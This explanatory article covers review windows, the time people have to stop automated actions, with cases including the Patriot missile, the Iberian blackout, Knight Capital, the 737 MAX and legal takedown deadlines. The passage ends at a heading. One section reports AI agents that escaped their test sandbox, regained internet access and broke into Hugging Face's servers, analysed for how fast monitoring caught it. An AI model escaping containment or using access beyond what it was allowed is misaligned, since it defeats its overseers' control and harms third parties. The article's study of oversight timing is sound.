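# The review window: how response deadlines limit human intervention in automated systems

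## What a review window is

A review window is the period in which a person can still approve, change or stop an automated action before it takes effect or does harm. Pilots get one when a collision warning sounds, as do air-defence crews, bank staff who check payments before the money leaves, and programmers who supervise software agents. A window can last seconds or days. Its length matters because engineers and regulators often count on a person to catch a machine's mistakes, and a person can only do that while the window is open. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, treats this as the most consequential stage of human oversight. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls it the "critical window" and, in discussing self-driving cars, says the operator must have enough time to react and an interface that makes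 a timely response possible.

### One fault on a timeline

Suppose a chemical plant's control software opens the wrong valve and a tank begins to fill. If nobody closes the valve, the tank overflows after 12 minutes and the spill is irreversible.

| Minute | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The valve opens and the tank starts to fill |
| 2 | A level sensor detects the fault and the alarm sounds; the review window opens |
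| 5 | An operator notices the alarm |
| 9 | The operator has judged the case and orders the valve shut |
| 10 | The valve is shut, one minute after the order |
| 11 | Last moment at which an order to shut the valve would still work; the review window closes |
| 12 | The tank overflows |

The overflow is the point of no return, the moment after which stopping the action no longer prevents the harm. The time available is the time from the onset of the problem to the point of no return, minus the time it takes to detect the problem and the time a stop takes to work. Here that is 12 − 2 − 1 = 9 minutes. The time required is the time a reviewer needs to notice a case and judge it accurately enough for the task, here 3 + 4 = 7 minutes. The time margin is the time available minus the time required, here 9 − 7 = 2 minutes.

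It is useful to distinguish detection, which sensors and alarms do, from noticing, which people do. Designers sometimes delay an alarm on purpose after a sensor has detected a problem. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes aircraft in which the fire bell stays silent when sensors detect an engine fire during take-off. The bell rings only once the aircraft has reached a certain height, 400 feet for example, or about 25 seconds after it reaches the speed at which the pilots must decide whether to take off. The pilots' time to respond starts when the bell rings.

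The time a stop needs to take effect is just as easy to overlook. In 1995 the pilots of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, began to climb as soon as a ground-proximity warning sounded. They had extended the speed brakes earlier and failed to retract them, and the aircraft crashed. Inagaki argues that a mechanism that retracted the brakes automatically could have prevented the crash. On that account, the aircraft responded too slowly even though the pilots reacted fast enough.

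The time required varies from case to case, so it should be treated as a distribution, because an average can hide the cases that matter. If nine alarms in ten take the plant operator a little under 7 minutes and the tenth takes 10, the average is still about 7 minutes and the average margin still about 2, but the tank overflows one time in ten. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, recommends basing early warnings of failing automation on estimates of the time users need to adjust to the extra work. The chapter also acknowledges that designers sometimes have no such estimate, or no way to give a warning in advance.

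### What the system does in the meantime

During a review window, an automated system can wait for approval, act unless someone vetoes the action, act while a person watches and can interrupt, or act first and be reviewed later.

The Patriot, a US air-defence missile system, has a semi-automatic mode in which an operator must approve each launch. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan call this management by consent in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*. In automatic mode, which they call management by exception, the computer decides and the operator has about 15 seconds to reject the decision. A veto window is a period like this, after which the system acts unless a person has stopped it.

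In practice, crews usually left the system in automatic mode, and its radar was prone to show false targets when other Patriot batteries were nearby. On 23 March 2003, during the Iraq war, a Patriot shot down a British Tornado. Two days later an American F-16 pilot, warned that a hostile radar was targeting him, fired at what turned out to be a Patriot battery. On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18. Cummings and colleagues consider 15 seconds too short to sort out a false target or to check another way whether an aircraft is a friend, which makes the margin on the timeline negative. The window was not the only fault, since the US Army admitted after its investigations that it had no standard for Patriot training and that the procedures for automatic mode were unclear.

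Approval and veto lead to different results when nobody answers. If the operator is looking elsewhere, a Patriot in semi-automatic mode holds its fire, while one in automatic mode launches. The default at expiry (what the system does when the window closes without an answer) therefore needs its own decision.

A driver who supervises a self-steering car has no request to approve and no countdown. The car acts continuously, and the driver can intervene at any moment but gets no signal that a review window has opened. In a fatal 2016 crash that the EDPS recounts, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky. The car could not warn about a truck it had not detected, so the driver had to detect the danger as well as judge how to respond.

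Review after the event suits actions that people can undo. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of flash crashes, in which high-speed trading programs have caused losses of billions of dollars within minutes. Market managers with adequate logs of the trades can often repair the damage. Later review suits software development less well. Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development*, imagine an AI agent that chooses an architectural dependency, meaning outside code that the rest of the program will rely on, and then writes the components and tests around it without asking anyone. By the time a developer looks, reconsidering the choice may mean substantial rework. There is no fixed deadline for the correction, but each step the agent takes adds to the work of making it, until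 nobody will bother.

One system can mix these arrangements. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents ranging from those that need confirmation for every action to those that carry out many steps alone. A company could let an agent search its records freely but require a person's approval before it pays an invoice.

### The veto window on the scale of automation

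Engineers usually place the veto window on a ten-step scale. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, devised it while studying the remote control of undersea vehicles, and Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, restated it. In the simplified version that Sheridan published in 1992, and that Inagaki reproduces, the steps are these:

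1. The computer gives no help and the person does everything.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a restricted time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for that.
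10. It decides and acts alone, ignoring the person.

On this scale, approval is level 5 and the veto window is level 6. Review afterwards falls under levels 7 to 9, though at level 8 the reviewer has to know to ask, and at level 9 the reviewer may never hear of the action. Interruption has no level because the scale treats an action as something that happens all at once. Level numbers also differ between scales. *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) uses five levels for weapons and puts the restricted time to veto at level 4, which on the older scale means only a suggestion.

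The bigger limitation is that a level does not specify how long the window lasts. A veto window of 15 seconds and one of 15 days are both at level 6. A low level does not guarantee a long window either. Inagaki puts the collision-avoidance system on airliners at level 4 because it tells the pilots to climb or descend but cannot start the manoeuvre itself. Even so, the pilots should begin the manoeuvre within 5 seconds. They have full authority and may disregard the advice if they are definitely sure that it is wrong, but they have almost no time to decide.

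Shneiderman objects more broadly that a single scale from human control to automation suggests that more of one must mean less of the other. He would measure the two separately. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected. By then, Parasuraman and colleagues had divided automation into four functions, each with its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. This division is useful for review windows, and it supports Shneiderman's view. Fitting the chemical tank with a sensor that detects the fault at minute 1 adds automation, but it also gives the operator more control because the margin grows from 2 minutes to 3.

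Experts disagree about whether to use a veto window for dangerous actions. The FAA standard recommends that automation only suggest actions where uncertainty and risk are greater, which rules out both level 6 (veto) and level 5 (approval). In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) calls a restricted time to veto unacceptable for weapons. It argues that a short veto leaves no room for doubt and reinforces automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer and stop looking for contrary evidence. The committee also rejects having a person approve a target chosen by a program, citing an experiment by Cummings in which people supervising Tomahawk missiles became significantly less accurate at this level when the computer's recommendation was wrong. Moving from veto to approval therefore changes what happens when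 the operator is silent, but by itself does little for an operator who answers too readily. The opposing argument is that some threats arrive too fast for human review. Shneiderman lists defensive weapons, along with airbags and pacemakers, among the devices that leave no time for a person to step in.

### Where deadlines come from

The tank's volume and the rate of flow set its deadline, and nobody can choose a different one once the valve is open. Defenders facing an adversary have just as little control over their deadline, because the crew cannot slow an incoming missile and an attacker may pick the moment that leaves them least time. When the window is very short, people cannot review each action before it happens. For airbags and anti-lock brakes, Shneiderman asks for extremely careful design, extensive testing, and monitoring of the devices in use, so people review the design and its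 record instead of individual deployments. He notes that in medical care, portfolio management or legal advice, there may be time to reflect on a recommendation and consult a colleague.

Other deadlines come from a law or a contract. Nannini and colleagues list customer-service agents that process refunds. If a shop promises refunds within a day, its staff have less than a day to stop a wrong one, although nothing irreversible happens to the customer or the shop at hour 24. The shop can rewrite its promise. A legislature can amend a statutory time limit, with more trouble. (A legal duty to provide human oversight is a different matter and need not come with any time limit at all.)

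Workload creates deadlines that nobody wrote down. A reviewer who receives 120 cases in an eight-hour shift has 4 minutes for each, regardless of the harm at stake or the time a sound judgment takes. If each case needs the 7 minutes of the tank example, one person can manage 68. Other work can also delay the start of a review. If the tank's operator is busy with something else until minute 5, they start to notice the alarm three minutes late, and a margin of 2 minutes becomes −1. In the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, operators faced hundreds of alarms and warnings in a very short time. Cummings and colleagues write that the operators coped by concentrating on several wrong explanations. The researchers also report a simulation in which people supervised Tomahawk missiles in flight. Performance and awareness of the situation were significantly worse with 16 missiles than with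 8 or 12, whether targets came up quickly or slowly. The researchers acknowledge that this result is narrow, but studies of air traffic control found a similar decline beyond 16 aircraft.

People can change all of these deadlines except the one set by the physical process or the adversary. An employer, for example, can hire a second reviewer, send fewer cases to review, or slow the system that produces them. The shortest deadline sets the limit, so it helps to know where it comes from. If a plant's tank allows 9 minutes for review but its staffing allows only 4, the plant has a staffing problem that faster sensors will not solve.

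### The price of a longer window

The usual way to extend a deadline is a hold, a deliberate delay of an action so that a person can review it. A longer hold lets the reviewer catch more errors. The detection curve, D(t), gives the share of wrong actions that review has caught by time t. But the reviewer does not know in advance which actions are wrong, so the hold also delays correct actions, some of which are urgent. The harm or loss from the delay is the wait cost, which depends on how long the delay lasts.

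If an agent writes a repair for a server that is leaking customer records, a 24-hour hold gives colleagues a day to find out whether the repair breaks something else. If the repair is sound, the records leak for another day. Suppose that review catches 60% of faulty changes within the first hour and 70% by the end of the day. The last 23 hours then add ten percentage points, which may well justify the wait for a change to the payroll system but come nowhere near justifying it for the leak. The EDPS cites a warning from legal scholars that combining people and machines can produce the worst of both, with human slowness delaying a fast algorithm and the algorithm's speed impairing human judgment.

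A reviewer can also intervene too soon. Reichel and colleagues point out that a developer who interrupts an agent early may lack the information for an informed decision, while one who waits finds later work already built on the agent's choice. They do not think a pause is always worthwhile, since people can also monitor the agent as it works or review the result afterwards. They have reviewed 20 sources on slow software development, most of which assume that people write the code themselves, but they have yet to run the experiment comparing pauses, monitoring and later review.

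Setting a review window therefore starts with finding the deadline, measuring how long people need to judge well, and comparing the two to see whether a person can act in time. The next steps are to gain time before harm occurs, set the length of any hold, choose what happens when nobody answers, staff the queue, and test whether the review works.

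## Find the deadline

To find the deadline, an engineer works backwards from the harm that review should prevent. The engineer identifies the point after which that harm can't be prevented, then subtracts the time needed to detect the problem and stop the system.

The choice of which harm to prevent can change the deadline more than any measurement does. In the tank example, the harm was an overflow at minute 12, which left the operator 9 minutes. Suppose the tank stands inside a wall that would hold the spilled chemical for another 20 minutes, and the main concern is the river outside. The point of no return then moves to minute 32, and the operator has 29 minutes. But if the rising liquid starts to push toxic vapour out of a vent at minute 8, the operator has only 5 minutes to prevent that. To prevent all three harms, the operator has to act within those 5 minutes.

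The time available, like the time required, varies from one fault to the next, so the deadline should be based on the faults that leave the least time. Suppose the tank fills in 12 minutes with one pump running and in 6 with two. The level sensor sits at a fixed height, so the liquid reaches it after 2 minutes with one pump and after 1 with two. Closing the valve takes 1 minute in both cases, which leaves 12 − 2 − 1 = 9 minutes with one pump and 6 − 1 − 1 = 4 with two. If one fault in ten happens with both pumps on, the average is 8.5 minutes, but an operator who needs 7 will be too late for that one.

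The subtraction is best done separately for each kind of fault. Combining the shortest filling time (6 minutes) with the longest detection time (2 minutes) gives 3 minutes, but those two times never occur together in this plant. When nobody knows whether the times vary together, the pessimistic figure is still safer.

How short the deadline needs to be depends on how serious the harm is and how often faults occur. At a plant with 1,000 faults a year, a deadline short enough for 99% of them is too long for about ten a year. That may be tolerable for a puddle on the floor but hardly for a toxic leak. Past records are a weak guide because the fastest cases are rare and may not have happened yet. The pumps' maximum flow limits how quickly a fault can cause harm, regardless of what has happened at the plant before.

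Some harms have no single point of no return because the loss grows from the first second. Whoever sets the window then has to choose the largest loss they can accept and use the moment the loss would reach that amount as the deadline.

### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025 the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost electricity. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, convened 49 experts for the main inquiry. Their *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) found that excessive voltage caused the collapse, the first time this had happened in Europe. The timeline below combines times from the report with those in *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the report in the trade journal Power Magazine.

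| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | Power oscillates across the Iberian grid |
| 12:19–12:22 | A second, slower oscillation runs across the European grid |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to rise at many points in Spain |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, and with it 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnects in several regions |
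| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects |

The power stations that disconnected had been helping to hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth through the lines without doing useful work. Too much reactive power raises the voltage. When protective equipment disconnected a station because the voltage was too high, the grid absorbed less reactive power, so the voltage rose further and the next station disconnected.

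The backward calculation treats the blackout as the harm and 12:33:19 as the point of no return, though the cascade may have been unstoppable some seconds earlier. Voltage had started to rise at 12:32:00, which left at most 79 seconds for the whole response. The operators' main tool was the shunt reactor, a large coil that absorbs reactive power and lowers the voltage. In Spain, these reactors were switched by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and ENTSO-E concludes that manual switching took too long for operators to connect the rest. If connecting a reactor takes one minute (an assumption, for illustration), 19 seconds remain to detect the rise, notice it and decide what to do. Counted from the first disconnection at Granada, the window is 22 seconds, which is shorter than the assumed switching time.

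In the half hour before the collapse, by contrast, the operators had time to act and did. To calm the oscillations, Spanish and French operators cut exports across the border and reconnected power lines inside Spain. According to Power Magazine, this worked but also raised the voltage, since lightly loaded lines tend to run at a higher voltage. The oscillations had also temporarily lowered the voltage, so some shunt reactors had been disconnected only minutes before they were needed.

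Between 12:22 and 12:32, operators had about ten minutes in which the oscillations had stopped and they could still have switched reactors by hand. This was probably the last chance for a person to intervene. The panel's simulations support the view that acting then could have worked, since larger reserves for absorbing reactive power could have prevented the cascade. They do not show that the operators should have known to act. The operators had dealt with the oscillations, which were the danger they had been watching for. By 12:32 the voltage had settled below 420 kilovolts, inside the normal European range, and no European blackout had ever begun this way.

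An alarm set at the upper voltage limit in the Spanish rules would not have helped much. The rules let the 400-kilovolt grid run at up to 435 kilovolts for short periods, but power stations had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. The alarm would therefore have sounded just as some stations were allowed to disconnect, and only 5 kilovolts before the others were. Elsewhere in Europe the upper limit is 420 kilovolts. An alarm at that level would sound 15 to 20 kilovolts before the same stations could disconnect.

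Even that overstates the warning, because some stations disconnected at voltages below those the rules required them to withstand, and some did so instantly, without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Rooftop solar systems also dropped out, and grid operators could neither see nor control most of them. A deadline calculated from the rules would have been too late. The point of no return depends on the equipment's actual settings, which someone has to check.

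Spain and Portugal had automatic defences that cut off customers in stages when generation fell short. These worked as designed but could not stop the collapse, because their designers had mainly planned for falling frequency and the problem was rising voltage. The panel now recommends that grid operators switch shunt reactors automatically.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, bought and sold shares by mistake for about 45 minutes and eventually lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US securities regulator, traces the mistake to the installation of new trading software in the preceding days. A technician had failed to copy the software to one of eight servers. That server still held an old function, called Power Peg, which the new software accidentally switched on. The function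 no longer counted the shares it had already traded, so it kept sending orders after the customers' orders were complete, and the system made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

This is a harm that grows from the first second. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, so a firm willing to lose $50 million would have had about 5 minutes from the opening of the market, less the time to detect the fault and disconnect. (The true path was less even, since the final loss depended on the prices at which Knight could get rid of the shares.)

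Knight had set a much lower limit of $2 million on the total position of the account where the unwanted shares piled up. By the end, Knight held positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both the shares it had bought and those it had sold without owning them. At a steady pace, that is nearly $2.5 million a second, so the account would have passed its limit in less than one second. Nobody can enforce such a limit by watching a screen, and Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders.

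Senior staff saw a large position building up in the account when the market opened, so detection was not the main problem. But their monitoring screen did not display the limits, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also mixed shares from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new position was coming from. The technology team tried to find the cause while the system kept trading. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which switched on the old function there too and made the problem worse.

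Most of the 45 minutes therefore went on diagnosis. Deciding to disconnect the system would have been simpler, since a person can see that trading is out of control long before they know why. The SEC found that Knight's technology staff had lacked clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Anyone calculating a deadline should ask which decision the reviewer has to make in that time, because deciding whether to stop a system may take a minute when finding the fault takes an hour.

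Knight had a better opportunity to intervene before the market opened at 9:30. Between about 8:01 and the open, an internal system sent staff 97 automatic emails that named the order-routing system and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". If the first wrong trade is the harm and 9:30 was the last chance to prevent it, Knight had about 89 minutes from the first email. If taking a server out of service needed 10 minutes, staff had about 79 minutes to notice the emails and decide what to do.

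Knight's staff may not have been able to use those 79 minutes. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003, so the name may have meant little to anyone who opened one. The regulator calls the emails a potential opportunity to find and fix the fault, and says that a procedure for monitoring them could have prevented the losses. That seems right, but Knight had no such procedure, and a message does not start a review window unless someone has a duty to read it.

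An even longer window had opened when the technician missed the server. The installation began on 27 July, five days before the losses. The SEC says a simple double-check could have caught the mistake, but Knight had no written procedure that required one.

In both cases, the visible failure was a poor point from which to measure the time available to respond. Someone looking for a deadline should work back to the earliest sign a person could have acted on, then ask whether that person could have told it apart from ordinary noise. At Knight, the sign included the name of the faulty function, and turning it into an alarm would have taken little effort. In Spain, voltages had been varying more than usual since the morning, and an alarm for every such change might have sounded on many days when no failure followed.

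### When an adversary sets the pace

Unlike a tank, which fills no faster than its pumps allow, an attacker can look for a quicker route. Defenders of computer networks face two deadlines that attackers can shorten in this way. The first is what security companies call breakout time, the interval between an intruder getting into a first machine and spreading to others. The second starts when someone publishes a software flaw and ends when attackers begin to exploit it.

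Suppose a company learns of a published flaw 3 hours after its disclosure and needs 4 hours to install the fix on all its machines. If attackers need a day to exploit the flaw, the company has 24 − 3 − 4 = 17 hours to test the fix and decide whether to install it. If they need 5 hours, the time available is −2 hours, so attackers can exploit the flaw before the fix is fully installed, even if the company decides instantly. When attackers find a flaw before anyone publishes it, the company gets no warning. Averages are even less useful here than in the chemical plant, because a company cannot count on facing an average attacker.

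In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents regained internet access on 8 July and first ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. By 12 July they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, and the company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

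Hugging Face and OpenAI had different deadlines. Hugging Face had about a day, perhaps less, between the first break-in and the agents' spread through its systems. OpenAI could have acted from 8 July, but its alert came eight days after the break-in. Its time available to prevent the break-in was therefore about minus eight days, and a faster review could not have prevented it.

In October 2026 OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system. Business Today reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents had left the test environment, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. If stopping the agents takes an hour, people would have had about 29 hours to read the alert and act on it. That is far longer than in Spain or at Knight, entirely because of earlier detection.

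Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology publication, points out that the result is the company's own reconstruction and that no independent validation has appeared. OpenAI had also expanded the system because of this incident, so the replay is weak evidence of how quickly it would catch something unfamiliar. The times are also hard to reconcile. The dates OpenAI gave in August put at least two days between the agents' return to the internet and the break-in, so the replay may count from a later moment. The sensible figure for setting a deadline is 30 hours because it is the shorter one.

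The deadline is 30 hours only if the harm is the breach of Hugging Face. If the harm is an agent reaching the internet at all, an alert 30 minutes later comes too late. Agents that went straight for a target could also have done damage well within 30 hours. These agents took days, but the next ones may be faster, and a company that plans around this case is treating a single observation as the shortest time an attack could take.

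### Deadlines made by law

Some deadlines need no calculation because a law states them. Online platforms, which often use software to find and remove posts, face several. Under the European Union's 2021 regulation on terrorist content, a platform has one hour to remove material after receiving an order from a national authority. India's 2026 rules give platforms three hours to act on an order from a court or the government, down from 36. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image published without consent, counted from a valid request by the person shown or someone acting for them.

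A person at the platform gets less than the stated time. If an EU order takes 15 minutes to reach the right employee and the removal takes 5 minutes to take effect across the platform's servers, 40 minutes of the hour remain. That is probably enough to check that the order is genuine and points to the right post, but rarely enough to get legal advice on, for instance, whether the post is journalism or satire. With the same delays, the Indian limit leaves 2 hours and 40 minutes, in which an employee might reach a lawyer but would struggle to settle a disputed case in an unfamiliar language.

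The American limit is much longer, but the platform has more to do in that time. In the EU and Indian cases, an authority or a court has judged the material before the time limit begins. Under the Take It Down Act, the request comes from a private person, and the platform's staff may be the first to judge whether it is valid. They may have to work out who is in the picture and whether that person agreed to its publication, and someone could use a false request to get a lawful image removed.

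The 48 hours also include nights and weekends. If a platform's reviewers work from nine to five on weekdays, they have 16 working hours to handle a request that arrives at 9 a.m. on Monday, but none for a request that arrives at 5 p.m. on Friday, because it expires at 5 p.m. on Sunday. An average over the week would hide this difference, and anyone who wants to misuse the procedure can send a request late on Friday afternoon.

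A platform that removes an intimate image in the 47th hour has met the legal deadline but may have done little for the person in the picture, because people can copy the image within minutes of its publication. The platform therefore has to find both the legal deadline and the time it has before the image spreads, which is usually shorter.

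## Measure how long people need to judge well

The time margin depends on both the deadline and the time the reviewer needs. The time from the alarm to the reviewer's answer is a good measure of the time needed when only one answer makes sense, as when a driver sees a wall ahead and brakes. When the reviewer has to choose between answers, it shows only how soon they chose, and they may have chosen wrongly.

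Suppose a clerk approves payments that a company's software has prepared, and clicks "approve" after 10 seconds on average. Some requests come from fraudsters posing as a supplier with a new bank account. To catch one, the clerk has to phone the supplier, which takes 6 minutes, so judging the request well takes more than 6 minutes. If the company sets a 1-minute review window because its staff respond in 10 seconds, the clerk will answer nearly every request in time but catch almost no fraud of this kind.

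The time required also depends on how accurate the reviewer has to be. If checking the sender's email address for 1 minute catches half of the false payment requests, 1 minute is enough for a company that can afford to pay the other half. Anyone measuring this time should set the required accuracy first, then find out how long people need to reach it.

### Why the average misleads

Even the simple time to respond is hard to sum up in one number. Nobody can answer in less than zero seconds, but a few people take many times longer than most. Those few pull the mean above the median, the time by which half of the people have answered. Engineers who analyse the reliability of nuclear power plants describe this pattern with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the response times follow a bell curve. The chance that a control-room crew has not responded when the window closes is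 then:

P(no response in time) = 1 − Φ(ln(Tw/T½)/σ)

Tw is the window, or the time available in the tank example. T½ is the median response time, and σ is the standard deviation of the response times on a logarithmic scale. ln(Tw/T½)/σ is the number of standard deviations by which the window exceeds the median on that scale. Φ, the standard normal distribution, converts that number into the share of crews who have responded by the end of the window.

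With a median of 4 minutes and a spread of 0.7, the formula gives these results:

| Window (minutes) | Window ÷ median | Standard deviations above the median | Crews too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.32 | 37% |
| 10 | 2.5 | 1.31 | 10% |
| 20 | 5 | 2.30 | 1% |

The mean response time in this example is about 5.1 minutes. If a plant set its window at the mean, more than a third of its crews would respond too late. To cut the failures to one in a thousand, the window would have to be about 35 minutes, nearly nine times the median. The share of late crews also depends heavily on the spread. With a 10-minute window and the same 4-minute median, 1% of crews are too late when the spread is 0.4, compared with 18% when it is 1.

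The data behind the formula came mainly from experiments in the late 1980s by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the research body of the US power companies. EPRI timed crews of licensed operators responding to simulated accidents in full-scale replicas of their control rooms. The crews were awake and already in the room, and they knew that a simulator session usually includes an accident. Although the experiments are a good guide to how such crews vary, they poorly predict how a lone night-shift operator would respond.

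They are also a poor guide to rare failures, as any experiment of practical size would be. If 100 crews all respond in time, the true failure rate could still be about 3%. An estimate of one in a thousand therefore comes almost entirely from the shape of the curve rather than from observed slow crews.

The formula assumes that every crew will eventually respond correctly and that crews differ only in speed. This assumption fails when a crew settles on a wrong diagnosis, as the operators at Three Mile Island did. Suppose 2% of crews misdiagnose the fault and never correct themselves. With a 20-minute window, the total failure rate would be 3% instead of 1%. With a 60-minute window, the formula predicts fewer than one failure in 10,000, but the actual rate would still be 2%. EPRI later published a separate method for such errors, based on causes such as misleading instruments and skipped steps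 in a procedure.

Distraction causes a similar problem, because an operator who never notices the alarm has no response time to record. Adding a second operator helps less when both can miss the alarm for the same reason. Two operators who each miss a 10-minute deadline 10% of the time will both miss it only 1% of the time if their misses are independent. If a broken loudspeaker can keep both from hearing the alarm, they will both miss the deadline more often than that.

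### Drivers taking back control

Some cars steer themselves and alert the driver to take over when they reach a situation they can't handle. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, with 4,556 participants, of how long drivers need to take over. Drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to brake, steer or press a button after the warning, or after the dangerous event if there was no warning.

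That figure is an average of 520 group averages, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, so it doesn't show how slow some groups were, or how slow some drivers were within each group. Groups with a higher mean also tended to have a much wider spread.

A rough calculation suggests that if the mean is 2.72 seconds, around 7% of drivers might take longer than 5 seconds. In the 14 studies that reported both figures, the mean was about 12% higher than the median. If the times follow a lognormal distribution, this difference implies a median of about 2.4 seconds and a standard deviation of about 0.48 for the natural log of the times.

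This only illustrates the shape of the distribution. Zhang and colleagues warn that their analysis cannot show what time budget is safe, because accidents may come from extreme cases such as a driver who has fallen asleep. The averages also leave out participants who never reacted. Nearly all the studies used simulators, where drivers may feel less pressure to hurry because they can't get hurt.

The slowest group had a 60-second countdown and took 19.8 seconds on average. These drivers probably could have acted sooner but had no reason to. In studies that compared a long time budget with a short one, drivers with the long budget took 1.35 seconds longer on average. Zhang and colleagues suggest that drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their posture before taking over. Drivers with little time sometimes respond quickly but dangerously, by braking or steering too hard.

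A response time measured with one window may therefore not apply to another. Drivers who respond within 3 seconds when they have 5 might take longer if they had 20, and 3 seconds may not be enough for them to drive well. Zhang and colleagues summarise earlier reviews that tried to account for how well drivers took over. One considered less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another found 10 seconds adequate. The UN rule for automated cars also uses 10 seconds.

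Takeover time also depends on what the driver was doing beforehand. Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds to the average, and having closed eyes added 1.19 seconds, though the second figure comes from few studies. Drivers were also one second faster the second time they took over. Since 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under several conditions, many of the published times probably come from drivers who had just practised, and a driver who has not had to take over for six months may need longer.

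### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed it was pointing too steeply into the oncoming air. A faulty sensor could trigger it by mistake. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, reported in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that Boeing had assumed pilots would recognise the problem and act immediately. This assumption was consistent with FAA guidance.

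CBS News, drawing on the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the aircraft, puts the assumed response time at about four seconds. That assumption was one reason Boeing classed the failure as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. But in a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to diagnose the fault and respond, and called the condition catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the result, and Business Jet Traveler quotes the committee's finding that it had no duty to do so and that the four-second assumption was also in federal guidelines.

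One test pilot's 10-second response doesn't establish how long pilots in general need, but it should have raised doubts about the 4-second assumption. Boeing could have resolved those doubts by testing more crews.

Boeing tested pilots in a simulator, but the test left out much of what makes the fault hard to recognise. The engineers moved the stabiliser, the part of the tail that tilts the nose up or down, without simulating the broken sensor. In real failures, the sensor also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and set off alerts about airspeed and altitude, so crews had to work out which of several warnings mattered most.

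The NTSB compared how three crews responded to the real fault. The first crew, on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, corrected the nose's position several times before the captain switched off the stabiliser's motor, and they landed safely. On the aircraft's next flight, a different crew countered the software more than 20 times in about six minutes but did not switch off the motor. They failed to fully counter the last few stabiliser movements, and the crash killed all 189 people on board.

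The third crew flew an Ethiopian Airlines aircraft in March 2019. The captain began to correct the nose about 12 seconds after the software's first push began and about three seconds after it ended. Shortly after a second push, the crew apparently switched off the motor, as the procedure required. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, and they had to keep pulling on the controls. Flight data indicate that the motor was on again about 32 seconds before impact. The software pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people on board died.

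The second Lion Air crew kept responding to the software, so timing each correction would not have revealed the problem. They needed to recognise that the movements were one continuing fault with its own procedure, and they did not do so in six minutes. The Ethiopian crew used the right switches, but by then that alone could not restore normal control. An assumed response time of four seconds did not allow for diagnosing the fault or for the work that remained afterwards.

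Polek (2019) reports in *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* that, after the first 737 Max crash, US authorities concluded that 99 of 100 crews could react successfully within 10 seconds. Even on that hopeful estimate, the FAA projected that the MCAS fault could cause 15 more crashes. A 1% failure rate is high for a fault that many crews might face over an aircraft's years in service.

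Test designers can also leave out the time people need to think. In January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 struck a flock of geese after taking off from New York's LaGuardia Airport and lost nearly all thrust in both engines. The captain landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people survived. Investigators later used a simulator to test whether the aircraft could have reached a runway. It reached one in 8 of 15 attempts, and in all 8 the pilots turned back immediately.

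Those pilots knew in advance what would happen and how they would respond. The investigators also ran one attempt with a 35-second delay, to allow for the time a crew needs to recognise the bird strike and choose a course, and it ended in a crash. A single run is weak evidence of the exact limit, but the comparison shows how a test can make a decision look possible by giving people the answer in advance.

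### The detection curve

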